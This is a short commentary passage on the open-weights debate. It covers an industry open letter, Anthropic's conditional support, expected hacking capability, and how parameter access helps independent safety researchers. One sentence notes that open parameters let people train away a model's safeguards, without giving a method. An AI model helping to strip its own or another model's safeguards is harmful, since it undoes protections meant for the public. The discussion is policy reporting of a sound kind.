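The dispute has continued. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes an open letter in favour of models with public parameters, supported by Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and over a hundred other companies. Anthropic didn't sign it, but said it supports such models if they don't have dangerous capabilities. According to Astral Codex Ten, the industry expects open models to be capable of dangerous hacking within a year, and the letter hardly addresses this.

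Safety learners have a direct interest in the outcome, because without a model's parameters a researcher can't attach a hook to it and can fine-tune it only if the company offers that as a service. Howard's team at Answer.AI has released free software that can train a 70-billion-parameter model on a desktop computer with two gaming GPUs, according to Willison, so an independent researcher can work with fairly large models at home. But access to the parameters also lets people train away a model's safeguards, and Howard accepts that an open model can never offer the same guarantees as a closed service.
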